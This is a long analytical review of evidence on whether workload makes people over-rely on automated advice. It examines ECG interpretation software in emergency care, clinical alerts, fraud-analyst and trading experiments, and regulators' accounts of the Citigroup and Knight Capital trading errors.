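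Busier physicians ordered more troponin tests for patients with chest pain. These blood tests detect damage to the heart muscle. Even if physicians who think less before ordering a test also think less before accepting a machine's reading, the extra tests might expose the machine's mistakes. A physician who accepted a false "normal" on the ECG could still discover the heart attack from the troponin result, though probably later.

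A second large study, *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (Martini, Monas and Hodgson, 2026), found slightly less testing as physicians saw more patients in a day. It analysed 287,925 visits to a Mayo Clinic emergency department in Arizona, where a computer assigned patients to physicians in rotation, so the physicians had even less choice of patients than those in San Francisco. After adjustment, 38.7% of the first patients a physician saw in a day had a computed tomography (CT) scan, compared with 36.8% of the seventeenth. The fall was largest for scans that require an injection of contrast dye, which take longer to arrange. The rate of scans without contrast, which physicians often use to look for a stroke or a head injury, did not change.

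The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Martini and colleagues measured something closer to accumulated work, since a physician's seventeenth patient arrives late in the shift, when the physician may have only three others. Handel and colleagues measured current demands and adjusted for time into the shift. The staff also differed. Residents handled about two-thirds of visits in San Francisco, whereas senior physicians in Arizona saw more than 90% of their patients without a resident or other junior colleague. Perhaps, under pressure, experienced physicians skip slow tests and less experienced ones order the standard set.

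### Should a "normal" ECG wait?

Reading tracings for other people's patients is one of the interruptions that keep emergency physicians busy. Some hospitals could avoid many of these interruptions by letting tracings that the machine labels normal wait until the physician sees the patient, perhaps hours later.

Deutsch and colleagues support this. They found no STEMI (a heart attack that raises the ST segment of the tracing) among 2,275 patients with a "normal" or "otherwise normal" label. None of these patients left hospital with a diagnosis of another acute coronary syndrome, the group of emergencies caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. Cardiologists disagreed with the machine about 74 of the tracings, but never because they saw a STEMI. About 40% of triage ECGs at that hospital received one of the two labels, so the time saved could be considerable.

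An emergency physician still looked at each of those tracings immediately, as usual. The study therefore tested how well the label predicted the diagnosis, not what would happen if physicians stopped looking. Of the patients, 98.6% went home, and the researchers did not follow them after that.

Other emergency physicians think the proposal is dangerous. In *Four patients with chest pain and ‘normal’ ECG*, McLaren describes a review, with three colleagues, of 394 emergency patients. Staff had sent them all for urgent treatment of a suspected STEMI, and each proved to have a coronary artery that needed it. The machine had labelled the first ECG normal or otherwise normal in 16 of them (4.1%). Kusterbeck reports in *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion* that the cases came from two city hospitals over seven years.

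Physicians recognised six of the 16 at once, despite the label. Those six patients reached the catheter laboratory, where cardiologists reopen blocked arteries, an average of 80 minutes after arriving, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Some of that difference may come from the patients rather than early recognition, since a physician is more likely to spot a clear tracing in someone who is obviously ill.

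The two results are compatible because Deutsch and colleagues looked for heart attacks among ECGs labeled normal, while McLaren studied only patients with heart attacks and checked whose ECGs had been labeled normal. Suppose a hospital records 10,000 triage ECGs, and 50 of the patients have a blocked artery. The machine labels 4,000 tracings normal, including those of 2 of the 50 patients (4%).

| 10,000 triage ECGs | Labelled normal | Any other label | Total |
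|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| No blocked artery | 3,998 | 5,952 | 9,950 |
| Total | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |

One normal label in 2,000 is then wrong in the way that matters here. A sample of 2,275 normal labels would contain about 1.1 such errors on average, and about a third of samples that size (32%) would contain none. A hospital could therefore easily find no misses in a study of that size even if it has some every year.

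McLaren argues that 4% is too low because the review left out patients whom staff never treated as having a STEMI, and their tracings are more likely to be subtle. The sample from Deutsch and colleagues puts some limit on how much higher the rate could be. If the machine labelled 20% of the 50 blocked arteries normal, the 4,000 normal labels would include 10 of them, and a sample of 2,275 would contain nearly six. The chance of finding none would be about 0.3%. This calculation assumes that hospitals eventually diagnose the patients they miss at first, which they may not if the patient goes home.

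The two sides also disagree about how to tell whether the machine was right. McLaren's *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG* criticizes a Canadian study by Langlois-Carbonneau and others, who concluded that an immediate reading by a physician does not change what happens to patients whose ECG the machine labels normal. They judged the machine against a cardiologist's later reading of the same tracing. One of their patients, a 68-year-old woman, had a final diagnosis of STEMI, but the cardiologist had also read her tracing as normal, so it did not count against the machine. McLaren would judge the label by whether the patient turned out to have a blocked artery.

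That is the better standard for deciding whether a patient can safely wait, but it is less useful for deciding whether a physician was wrong to trust the machine. If a cardiologist with plenty of time also sees nothing abnormal, a busy emergency physician who signs the tracing has not necessarily skipped a check. The objection is weaker against Deutsch and colleagues, who looked at final diagnoses as well as cardiologists' readings. As a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog points out, however, they acknowledge that they did not directly study blocked arteries without the STEMI pattern.

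For the same reason, the ten patients whom physicians did not recognise at once cannot all be counted as cases of automation bias. To know how many of the delays the label caused, researchers would have to show physicians equally subtle tracings without a label. The study of residents who saw a false heart attack on a printout included such a comparison group, but there is none for these ten patients.

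#### Interruptions and early catches

In the example, physicians would have to read 4,000 normal tracings promptly to have a chance of catching two blocked arteries. If they recognised 37.5% of the blockages, as in McLaren's review, they would catch one early for about every 5,300 tracings read. At 30 seconds each, including the time to return to their previous task, that is 44 hours of work for one patient who might be treated two and a half hours sooner. Ken Grauer, a physician and an editor of the blog that published McLaren's cases, says he needed less than five seconds per tracing. At that speed the work would take about seven hours, but he knew that all four patients had chest pain, and he was not managing a department at the time.

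Fewer interruptions might also help the patients with abnormal labels. Without the immediate readings, physicians in the example would catch 0.75 fewer blocked arteries early per 10,000 tracings. But if they were less distracted and recognised 2% more of the other 48 early, they would catch about one more. So a policy of trusting the machine more could, in principle, save more patients than it harmed. The case for letting tracings wait depends heavily on this gain, but neither side has measured whether fewer interruptions would produce it.

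Two changes could reduce the interruptions without giving up early readings altogether. Physicians could immediately read only the tracings taken for chest pain, which made up 58% of those in the study by Deutsch and colleagues. Alternatively, a better program could reread the normal tracings. The newer AI that Karim and colleagues tested flagged 29 of 37 first tracings that conventional software had labelled normal in patients with a blocked artery. Those were selected cases, so they do not show how many healthy people it would also flag. If it falsely flagged even 5% of normal tracings, physicians in the example would still face about 200 interruptions to find one or two patients.

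If a hospital did let tracings labeled normal wait, it would also change who makes the mistake. A physician who glances at the label and signs the tracing may be showing automation bias, but that can't explain an error on a tracing the physician has never seen. Likewise, a fraud analyst's automation bias can't explain a missed payment that never reached the queue.

### How often physicians change a reading

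Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared the machine's report with the physician's final version for 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The ECGs were recorded from 2011 to 2023 in wards, clinics and operating rooms as well as the emergency department. Physicians changed 31.3% of the machine's reports.

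Physicians changed ECG reports slightly more often outside normal working hours than during them. Off-hours ECGs made up 54% of the changed reports and 52% of the unchanged ones, which gives change rates of 32.0% off-hours and 30.4% during normal hours. If tired or short-staffed physicians were accepting readings without proper review, we would expect a lower rate off-hours. However, "off-hours" refers to when staff recorded the ECG, and a physician may have reviewed it the next morning. It is also a poor measure of load, since a night can be quiet. Patients whose reports physicians changed had faster heart rates on average, so their ECGs may have been harder for the machine to read.

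Physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, compared with 41.5% among those with 16 to 23 years. The rate was 28.4% among those with more than 36 years, so willingness to overrule the machine did not rise steadily with experience. Eight physicians supplied half of the reports, and their personal habits could easily account for some of this pattern.

Physicians removed terms related to ischaemia, including old and new heart attacks, 7,290 times and added them 869 times. The machine may well give too many such warnings. But physicians can also see a printed warning and recheck it, while nothing on the page alerts them to a missing one. The records would show the same imbalance if physicians caught most of the machine's false alarms and overlooked many of its misses.

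To find out, someone has to read the tracings again. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025), in *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, did so for 526 Polish patients and judged about 39% of the machine's reports wrong. Mistakes in both directions were about equally common. Because the machine and patients were different, subtracting the 31% from the 39% would not give the share of unchecked errors.

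### False rhythms in Swedish primary care

Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, reviewed the ECGs and records of 988 patients at 31 Swedish health centres. The machine had labelled all the ECGs as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm disorder. Experts who reread them found that 89 of the labels (9%) were false. Physicians had left 36 of those uncorrected, and 12 patients started unnecessary anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. None of the 12 had a major bleed.

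The researchers found the physician's own reading for only 77 of the 89 patients, and among these they put the share of uncorrected errors at 47%. The share across all 89 would be 40% if physicians had corrected the errors for the other 12 patients, and 54% if they had corrected none of them. Two earlier hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite found lower shares, of 24% and about 15%.

These are rare measurements of how often doctors err in real care when the machine's advice is wrong, but they do not isolate the effect of the machine. Some of the tracings were hard to read, and a family doctor might have mistaken them for atrial fibrillation without any label. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. About half of the patients had come for a routine appointment, so physicians can evidently leave many false readings uncorrected without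 the pressure of an emergency department. Routine clinics may be busy too, though, and nobody measured how busy these were.

### Why unchanged does not mean unchecked

A physician who studies a tracing for a minute and agrees with the machine leaves the same record as one who signs it without looking. The share of readings that physicians change is therefore a poor measure of how carefully they check. Leaving aside changes that were unnecessary, it is roughly

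q × s × d

where q is again the chance that the machine is wrong, s is the share of readings the physician checks, and d is the chance that a check finds an error.

Suppose a machine is wrong 10% of the time, and a physician checks half of its readings and finds 90% of the errors in those. The physician changes 4.5% of all readings. A second physician uses a machine that is wrong 5% of the time and checks every reading with the same skill. That physician also changes 4.5% of all readings, but misses only 10% of the machine's errors, while the first physician misses 55%.

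At Cedars-Sinai, the change rate fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, with a rise in between. Chiu and colleagues think software improvements may explain the fall, and newer versions did have lower change rates. But the rate would also fall if physicians came to trust the better software and checked its readings less, which may have happened here. The researchers counted any difference in the text as a change, so some of the earlier edits may have affected only wording. They also excluded reports that no physician had reviewed, which are the clearest examples of unchecked readings.

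Hospitals already have most of what they need to test whether load increases over-reliance on machine readings. Handel and colleagues used an audit log that records, to the second, when physicians place orders and look at results. Researchers could calculate each physician's load when they signed an ECG, and have experts reread a sample of the tracings without seeing the machine's label to find its errors. If physicians let more false readings stand at high loads than at low ones, after adjusting for how hard the tracings were to read, that would be good evidence that load increases over-reliance. Counting unchanged reports would not be enough, because the machine might make fewer mistakes on the patients who arrive at busy times.

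### Dismissed alerts

A dismissed alert is hard to interpret too, because many dismissals are sensible. In the largest study here, by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit, but no fewer when they saw more patients in a year. Results for other measures of demanding work were unclear. Clinicians whose patients had more illnesses accepted 18.9% of reminders, compared with 23.5% for the rest, but after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). The study took place in family clinics, and none of its measures tracked load from hour to hour.

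Emergency physicians do not necessarily dismiss more alerts than their colleagues. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports on 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia. Physicians overrode 21.9% of alerts in the emergency room, 25.8% on the wards and 28.8% in outpatient clinics. If the pressure of emergency work caused physicians to dismiss alerts, the emergency room should have had the highest rate. But departments prescribe different drugs and so get different alerts, and the study did not measure how busy anyone was.

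The Saudi physicians accepted more than 70% of alerts in every setting, while the New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of their drug alerts. A gap that large is probably due more to differences in the alerts and in how each system defines acceptance than to the people or their workload. Within New York, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert. These differences would make any effect of load hard to see in a comparison between hospitals, so researchers would do better to compare how the same clinicians respond to the same alerts in busy and quiet hours.

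Some alerts could reduce the load on doctors. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood results were back, because doctors spend so much of the day tracking them. Other interviewees said poor alerts did not tire them because they had stopped relying on those alerts.

### What emergency staff report

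Emergency clinicians report that high cognitive load harms their work. In *Emergency Clinicians’ Perceived Consequences of High Cognitive Load on Patient Care* (2026), 92 American clinicians rated its effects on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). The average was −29.5 for diagnosis and −26.1 for treatment. Experienced clinicians rated the harm about the same as newer colleagues did, although the researchers had expected them to report less, and they thought harm occurred in more of their shifts. They may be better at noticing it, or they may get harder shifts. The ratings cover performance in general, not the use of automated advice, and people who follow a wrong reading without checking it are unlikely to know they have done so.

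Surveys about AI in triage mostly measure attitudes. Petrica, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, questioned 151 people, but only 24 worked in emergency medicine, and many of the others were students or software engineers. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses in Shanghai, ten of whom had used AI in triage. The nurses valued it for relieving pressure and speeding up decisions, which suggests that they would rely on it most when the queue was longest. They also doubted its accuracy in complicated cases, and some feared that an awkward system would add to the pressure.

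## Experiments with fraud analysts and traders

Banks seldom let outsiders see how they investigate fraud, whereas hospitals sometimes open their records to researchers. *The design of user interfaces for the SPEEDD prototype*, a project report on a screen for card-fraud analysts, relied on published literature and informal conversations with bank staff because its authors had little access to the analysts' work. This limited access may be one reason experiments on fraud review involve either a few professionals or many volunteers.

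### Opening more windows than necessary

In *Drilling into dashboards*, Morar, Baber and colleagues (2019) studied card payments that are suspicious enough to trigger an alert but too ambiguous for a computer to handle alone. The computer suggested a known fraud pattern that the payment seemed to fit, and participants decided whether the suggestion was right and what to do next. The information they needed was either on the dashboard or in further windows they had to open.

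Participants adapted their decisions to the computer's confidence level. They also opened more windows than they had to, although they used their time efficiently and looked mostly at relevant information. If people skip checks mainly to save effort, participants should have opened fewer windows.

This is only mildly reassuring, because people can look at evidence without acting on it, as did the medical students who read that a flagged medicine was safe and still left it out. Adapting to the computer's confidence also helps only if that confidence is accurate, and a new type of fraud could lead the computer to make confident but wrong recommendations.

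### Professional analysts and real transactions

In an experiment by Jesus and others (2021), professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. They decided faster but much less accurately when they saw a model's fraud score than when they had only the transaction data. The drop in accuracy looks like automation bias. Explanations of the score restored much of the accuracy but took up some of the time saved.

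Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, used the same retailer and model but came to a different conclusion. The model gives each transaction a score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically accepts most transactions below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 of these transactions in each of seven conditions. They could approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

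Three of the conditions added an explanation of the score, listing the six facts about the transaction that had affected it most. Each condition used a different method to produce the explanation. Two other conditions showed fake explanations, which listed either random facts or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last digit of the card number.

| Information shown | Average time | Accuracy | Honest orders blocked | Frauds caught | Escalated |
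|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 79 s | 76.6% | 18.7% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51 s | 82.2% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and real explanation | 58–67 s | 80.9–83.2% | 8.0–12.1% | 38.4–40.5% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Data, score and fake explanation | 56–62 s | 81.2–82.7% | 9.5–10.0% | 29.9–38.7% | 1.2–1.6% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate. Accuracy improved almost entirely because they blocked fewer legitimate orders. They still caught about half of the frauds, so the score did not noticeably make them miss more.

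Most of the time saved probably came from escalating fewer transactions. The researchers added ten minutes for each escalated transaction to allow for the senior colleague's work. If the averages in the table include this penalty, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds and 13 of the 51. The analysts' own time would then have fallen from about 44 seconds to 38. Everyone also reviewed transactions without the score first, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

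The experiment is a weak test of over-reliance. All the scores came from the narrow range in which the model's predictions are uncertain, and a score of 540 gives an analyst little guidance. The researchers did not introduce misleading scores or vary how many transactions were waiting.

Explanations slowed the analysts down without making them more accurate. Analysts caught fewer frauds with real explanations than with the score alone, but each condition included only about 75 frauds, so a gap of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of up to 36% with an explanation.

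Analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations were fake than in any other condition, yet they did not escalate more transactions. They may have ignored the explanations and relied on the data and the score. But someone can also distrust what is on the screen and still not check further.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed parts of the earlier design to better match the analysts' real work. Jesus and others had selected transactions so that half were fraudulent, whereas the real share among reviewed transactions was 15%. They had also given analysts no way to escalate a doubtful case and had used 200 or 300 transactions per condition instead of 500.

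The share of fraud affects how accuracy should be interpreted. An analyst who approved every transaction would be right 50% of the time in the earlier experiment and 85% in the later one, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. Analysts used to seeing little fraud may also approve too many transactions when half are fraudulent.

The different mix alone does not explain the disagreement. If analysts in the later experiment had caught the same share of fraudulent transactions and blocked the same share of legitimate ones when half of all transactions were fraudulent, their accuracy would have been about 65% with the data alone, 69% with the score and 64–65% with real explanations. The score would still have helped and the explanations would not, which is the opposite of the earlier result. The analysts must have made different decisions in the two experiments, whether because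 of the design or by chance. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to say which change was responsible.

The later experiment also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue:

loss = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of honest orders blocked) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)

Approving a fraudulent $100 order therefore counts as a loss of $300, and blocking an honest one as a loss of $80. The 4 represents the value of the order plus three times that value in future business from the customer. Because the score mainly reduced the number of honest orders blocked, which is the less expensive mistake, the loss fell only slightly, from 9.5% to 8.9%. These weights are estimates based partly on the analysts' views, and a retailer more worried about losing customers would value the score more highly.

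The earlier result is poor evidence of automation bias among fraud analysts because it came from an artificial mix of transactions and did not recur in conditions closer to their normal work. Three analysts are too few to establish whether fraud analysts show this bias.

### Fake hotel reviews against the clock

Volunteers are easier to recruit than professionals, and researchers can give them wrong advice much more often. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each person judged 24 reviews, saw an AI system's verdict after each judgement, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

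Everyone did eight reviews under each of three incentives. In the first, they earned $0.50 for every correct answer. In the second, they also lost $0.80 for every wrong answer. In the third, they earned the $0.50 only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer to make their first judgement and 10% longer to consider the advice, but it hardly changed their accuracy. With the time limit, they took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and their accuracy fell slightly. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

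Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the AI, but their results do not fully support this. Among people who saw explanations of the AI's verdicts, those under time pressure were more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the AI was wrong, but also less likely to correct a wrong judgement when the AI was right. If they had relied more on the AI, they would have corrected more of their mistakes.

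Suppose someone disagrees with the AI about 20 reviews, and the AI is right about ten of them. Without a time limit, they switch to its answer on six of the ten where it is right and four of the ten where it is wrong. In a hurry, they switch on five of each. They follow the AI ten times in both conditions, but over-reliance, the share of its wrong answers they switch to, rises from 40% to 50% because they are worse at telling good advice from bad when hurried.

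The results for people who saw no explanations fit the researchers' account better. Under pressure, these people gave up more correct judgements, while their use of correct advice hardly changed. The paper's appendix reports that, across all groups, the share of correct judgements people kept when the AI was wrong was about four percentage points lower under pressure (p < 0.001). That analysis combines the financial penalty and the time limit in one variable, so it cannot show how much of the fall was due to the time limit.

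People judge these reviews correctly only about 55% of the time without help, so they have little reason to stick to their first answer. A fraud analyst with a customer's payment history usually has more evidence. The experiment tested the effects of time pressure and money, not cognitive load.

### Traders in charge of robots

Trading programs raise a different problem because they often carry out a person's instructions instead of giving advice. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) had 137 Australian students trade a share in a simulated market, mostly in groups of eight. The share paid an average of 50 cents in each of 15 periods, so everyone could work out that it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each period.

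Students in 13 of the 17 sessions could trade by hand and also start robots to trade for them. They chose a price and whether the robot should buy, sell or do both. In seven of these sessions, they could stop a robot at any time. In the other six, it ran until the end of the period, and students in three of those six sessions also paid a penalty if they did not start one in time.

The closest equivalent to an omission error here would be leaving a robot running after its price no longer made sense. The researchers did not count such mistakes, but students who could stop their robots often did. Each group started an average of 11.2 robots per period and stopped 9.4. The paper reports that students stopped only about a third of their robots, but it divides by the number of orders the robots placed, not the number of robots.

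Students who used a robot in one period were much more likely to use one in the next, and having just made a profit made no detectable difference. The profit figure included trades they made by hand, so it was a poor measure of the robot's performance, and the result is only weak evidence that students acted more from habit than careful evaluation. Students who started more robots earned more, but those who left a larger share of their orders to robots earned less. The researchers suggest that skilled traders may be better at knowing when to use a robot and when to trade by hand.

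Sessions with the penalty had significantly more sudden price jumps and crashes than sessions without robots, while the other robot sessions did not. Hurried students may have chosen their robots' prices badly. But the penalty also pushed them to use robots they might not have wanted, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the deadline. Only three sessions had the penalty.

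### Advice about investments

Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, gave 804 online participants conflicting investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. Participants were more inclined to follow the algorithm if they liked algorithms, and the expert if they thought well of human experts.

Investors who were more willing to take risks were more inclined to follow either recommendation. Because the recommendations contradicted each other, no one could follow both, so this may reflect a general readiness to invest more than it reflects trust in the source. The study measured only what people intended to do, and the conflict was between two advisers, not between the investor and the algorithm.

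A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others tested the second kind of conflict. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, reports that participants followed ChatGPT's advice even when it contradicted their own judgement, and followed it more often than advice from human experts. Voorter used a simpler version of the experiment's game to test whether a time limit would change how often people took advice.

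In each round, players could keep €10 or hand it to a partner, which increased it to €40. The partner could then keep everything or split it equally. Players saw the partner's last three choices and a recommendation that supposedly came from ChatGPT or another participant. They made 16 decisions without a timer and then 16 with a seven-second countdown, during which the word "HURRY" appeared.

The 71 participants followed about 59% of the advice both with and without the timer, and believing it came from ChatGPT rather than a person made no difference. The timer could still have raised or lowered the share followed by up to roughly six percentage points for each adviser. The thesis also gives the share followed as 41.5%, but this is probably the share rejected.

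There are several reasons not to read much into this result:

- The timed decisions always came second, so practice or boredom could have hidden an effect of hurrying.
- Seven seconds may be plenty of time to read three words and press one of two buttons.
- The researchers wrote all the advice themselves, and participants received course credit and not the money they were playing for.
- Nearly all the participants were students aged 18 to 24, and 90% were women.
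- A partner's past choices do not settle what they will do next, so the game could not show whether people were following bad advice.

Voorter also counts the timer as a form of cognitive load, but time pressure and cognitive load may have different effects. The thesis cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and others in which time pressure made people follow an AI's advice more, but cognitive load did not affect how much they trusted the AI compared with a person.

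### Which experiments tested what

The table compares six of these experiments. It omits the dashboard experiment, which mainly measured how people searched for information.

| Experiment | Participants | Varied load or time pressure | Planted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and others | Professional fraud analysts | No | No |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Three professional fraud analysts | No | No, but some explanations were fake |
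| Haduong and Smith | 302 online workers | Yes, a 30-second limit | Yes, half of the advice |
| Asparouhova and colleagues | 137 students | Partly, a deadline for starting a robot | No, the robots gave no advice |
| Pal and colleagues | 804 people online | No | No, two advisers disagreed |
| Voorter | 71 people, nearly all young students | Yes, a seven-second limit | No, the advice had no clear right answer |

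None of the six experiments combined professional participants, planted errors, and changes in cognitive load or time pressure. The hotel-review experiment came closest, but its participants were volunteers who could barely do the task without help.

A better experiment would take a lot of analysts' time. Suppose a long queue raised analysts' error rate on cases with wrong advice from 30% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a bank would need about 165 such cases with a short queue and 165 with a long one. If the software was wrong 5% of the time, analysts would have to review about 6,600 payments, nearly twice as many as in all seven conditions of Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment. Making the software wrong 20% of the time would cut the number to about 1,650, but analysts would probably notice the errors and check more carefully than they do at work.

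## Trading errors as regulators reconstructed them

Regulators' investigations cover professionals making costly mistakes at work, which the trading experiments did not. After a serious error, a regulator can obtain a firm's logs and establish almost minute by minute what was on a trader's screen. But each investigation covers very few errors, and it usually begins only because something went badly wrong.

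### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two British regulators fined Citigroup's London trading company a total of £61.6 million over its trading controls, after a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, each published the details in a *Final Notice* (2024).

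It was a public holiday in Britain, but many European exchanges were open. A client wanted to sell futures contracts on a world share index, a trade that would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares. One of the tools for working out how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader typed the order directly into the order-entry system.

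The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order became 349 share sales worth $444 billion in total.

The trader then looked at a field that normally shows an order's value, which is the number of units times the previous day's closing price. That morning the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

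At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel the whole order or override all the soft blocks at once, and overrode them without scrolling through the list. One soft block applied to orders worth more than $100 million in total. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, showed only that the total could not be found.

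A second window, for final confirmation, showed 291 remaining sales worth a total of about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times what the trader intended to sell. The trader clicked "OK", and the sales went to a program designed to spread them over the rest of the day.

| What happened to the order | Share sales | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
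| Rejected by the trading program | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $25 billion |

In just under 14 minutes, the program sold $1.4 billion of shares. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The report showed a large and rapidly growing bet on falling prices, when it should have shown a bet on rising prices. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. Citigroup lost $48 million.

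### What kind of error it was

The trader made an ordinary slip by typing a number into the wrong box, then overrode correct warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias. The PRA describes an earlier incident that may explain why. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of pop-up and later explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained traders to click through. That is plausible, but neither regulator reports how often the pop-up appeared or how often traders were right to override it.

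The effort of checking explains only part of the error. Reading all 711 warnings would have taken more than three minutes, at five seconds for each of about 40 screens, but reading the total in the confirmation window would have taken a second or two. The warnings were also a strong sign of trouble, because the intended sales averaged about $166,000 per stock and the soft block on individual sales started at $50 million.

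The trader may have assumed that a later control would catch any serious mistake. That would be closer to automation bias, because the trader would be treating the system's acceptance of an order as evidence that the order was sound. Such trust would have been partly justified, since automated controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value. However, the regulators do not report what the trader expected later controls to do. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but the London desk had none.

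The value field is the best evidence of automation bias in this case. The trader accepted a wrong figure from the software although correct figures were on the same screen, which resembles a commission error. But the trader was trying to check the order. The check failed because the software repeated the number the trader had typed, with a minus sign that may not have looked strange on a sale. People also tend to accept a number they expect to see, whether it comes from a computer or a colleague.

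### How busy the staff were

The regulators found that a tool and a price feed were down and that the trader was also checking a junior colleague's work, all of which probably added to the trader's load. But the notices do not record how many other orders the trader was handling, any deadline for this one, or how long the trader looked at each window. The holiday may also have made the morning quieter than usual. The case therefore cannot show that a heavy load caused the mistake.

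The evidence of pressure is better for the staff who were supposed to monitor orders. The desk responsible for internal orders had had a vacancy for a year, and its staff were on leave that morning. At 08:48 it handed its work to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Within seconds of the sales reaching the trading program, 284 alerts about unusually large orders appeared on the monitoring screen, but the covering desk did not pass them on.

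As the market fell, the covering desk answered clients' questions about it, called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. Alerts showing the cause were on the desk's own monitoring screen, visibly linked to a single trader. The clients' questions may explain why nobody connected the alerts to the fall later, but they don't explain why the desk missed the alerts at first, because the alerts appeared before the market fell. The desk's unfamiliarity with the other team's work is an equally good explanation.

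Another team monitored trading, but its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

The PRA describes two earlier monitoring failures at Citigroup. In May 2018, an exchange rejected matching orders to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares because they were too large. Monitoring staff split up the buy order and resubmitted part of it, but did not notice the rejected sell order until after the day's closing auction. The firm lost $2.7 million. The software did not link the two rejections or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts one by one. A long queue would make such a mistake more likely, but the PRA does not report how long the queue was.

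In May 2021, Citigroup's software sent an exchange about 600 orders a second, more than a million in all, before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did. Months earlier, a software bug had disabled the control that should have caught the repeated orders, so the firm's monitoring staff received no alert. This resembles an omission error more closely than the 2022 case does, but it would count as automation bias only if staff could have seen the problem elsewhere and did not look because there was no alert.

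### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million after staff failed to act on 97 automated emails. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings about its conduct.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code activated the old code on that server instead. The old code no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept trading. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. The eventual loss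 averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

The emails began at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. They named the system that sent out the orders and described the error as "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old code. According to the SEC, Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards. A heavy workload is not needed to explain this, since even people with plenty of time may ignore messages they are not expected to read.

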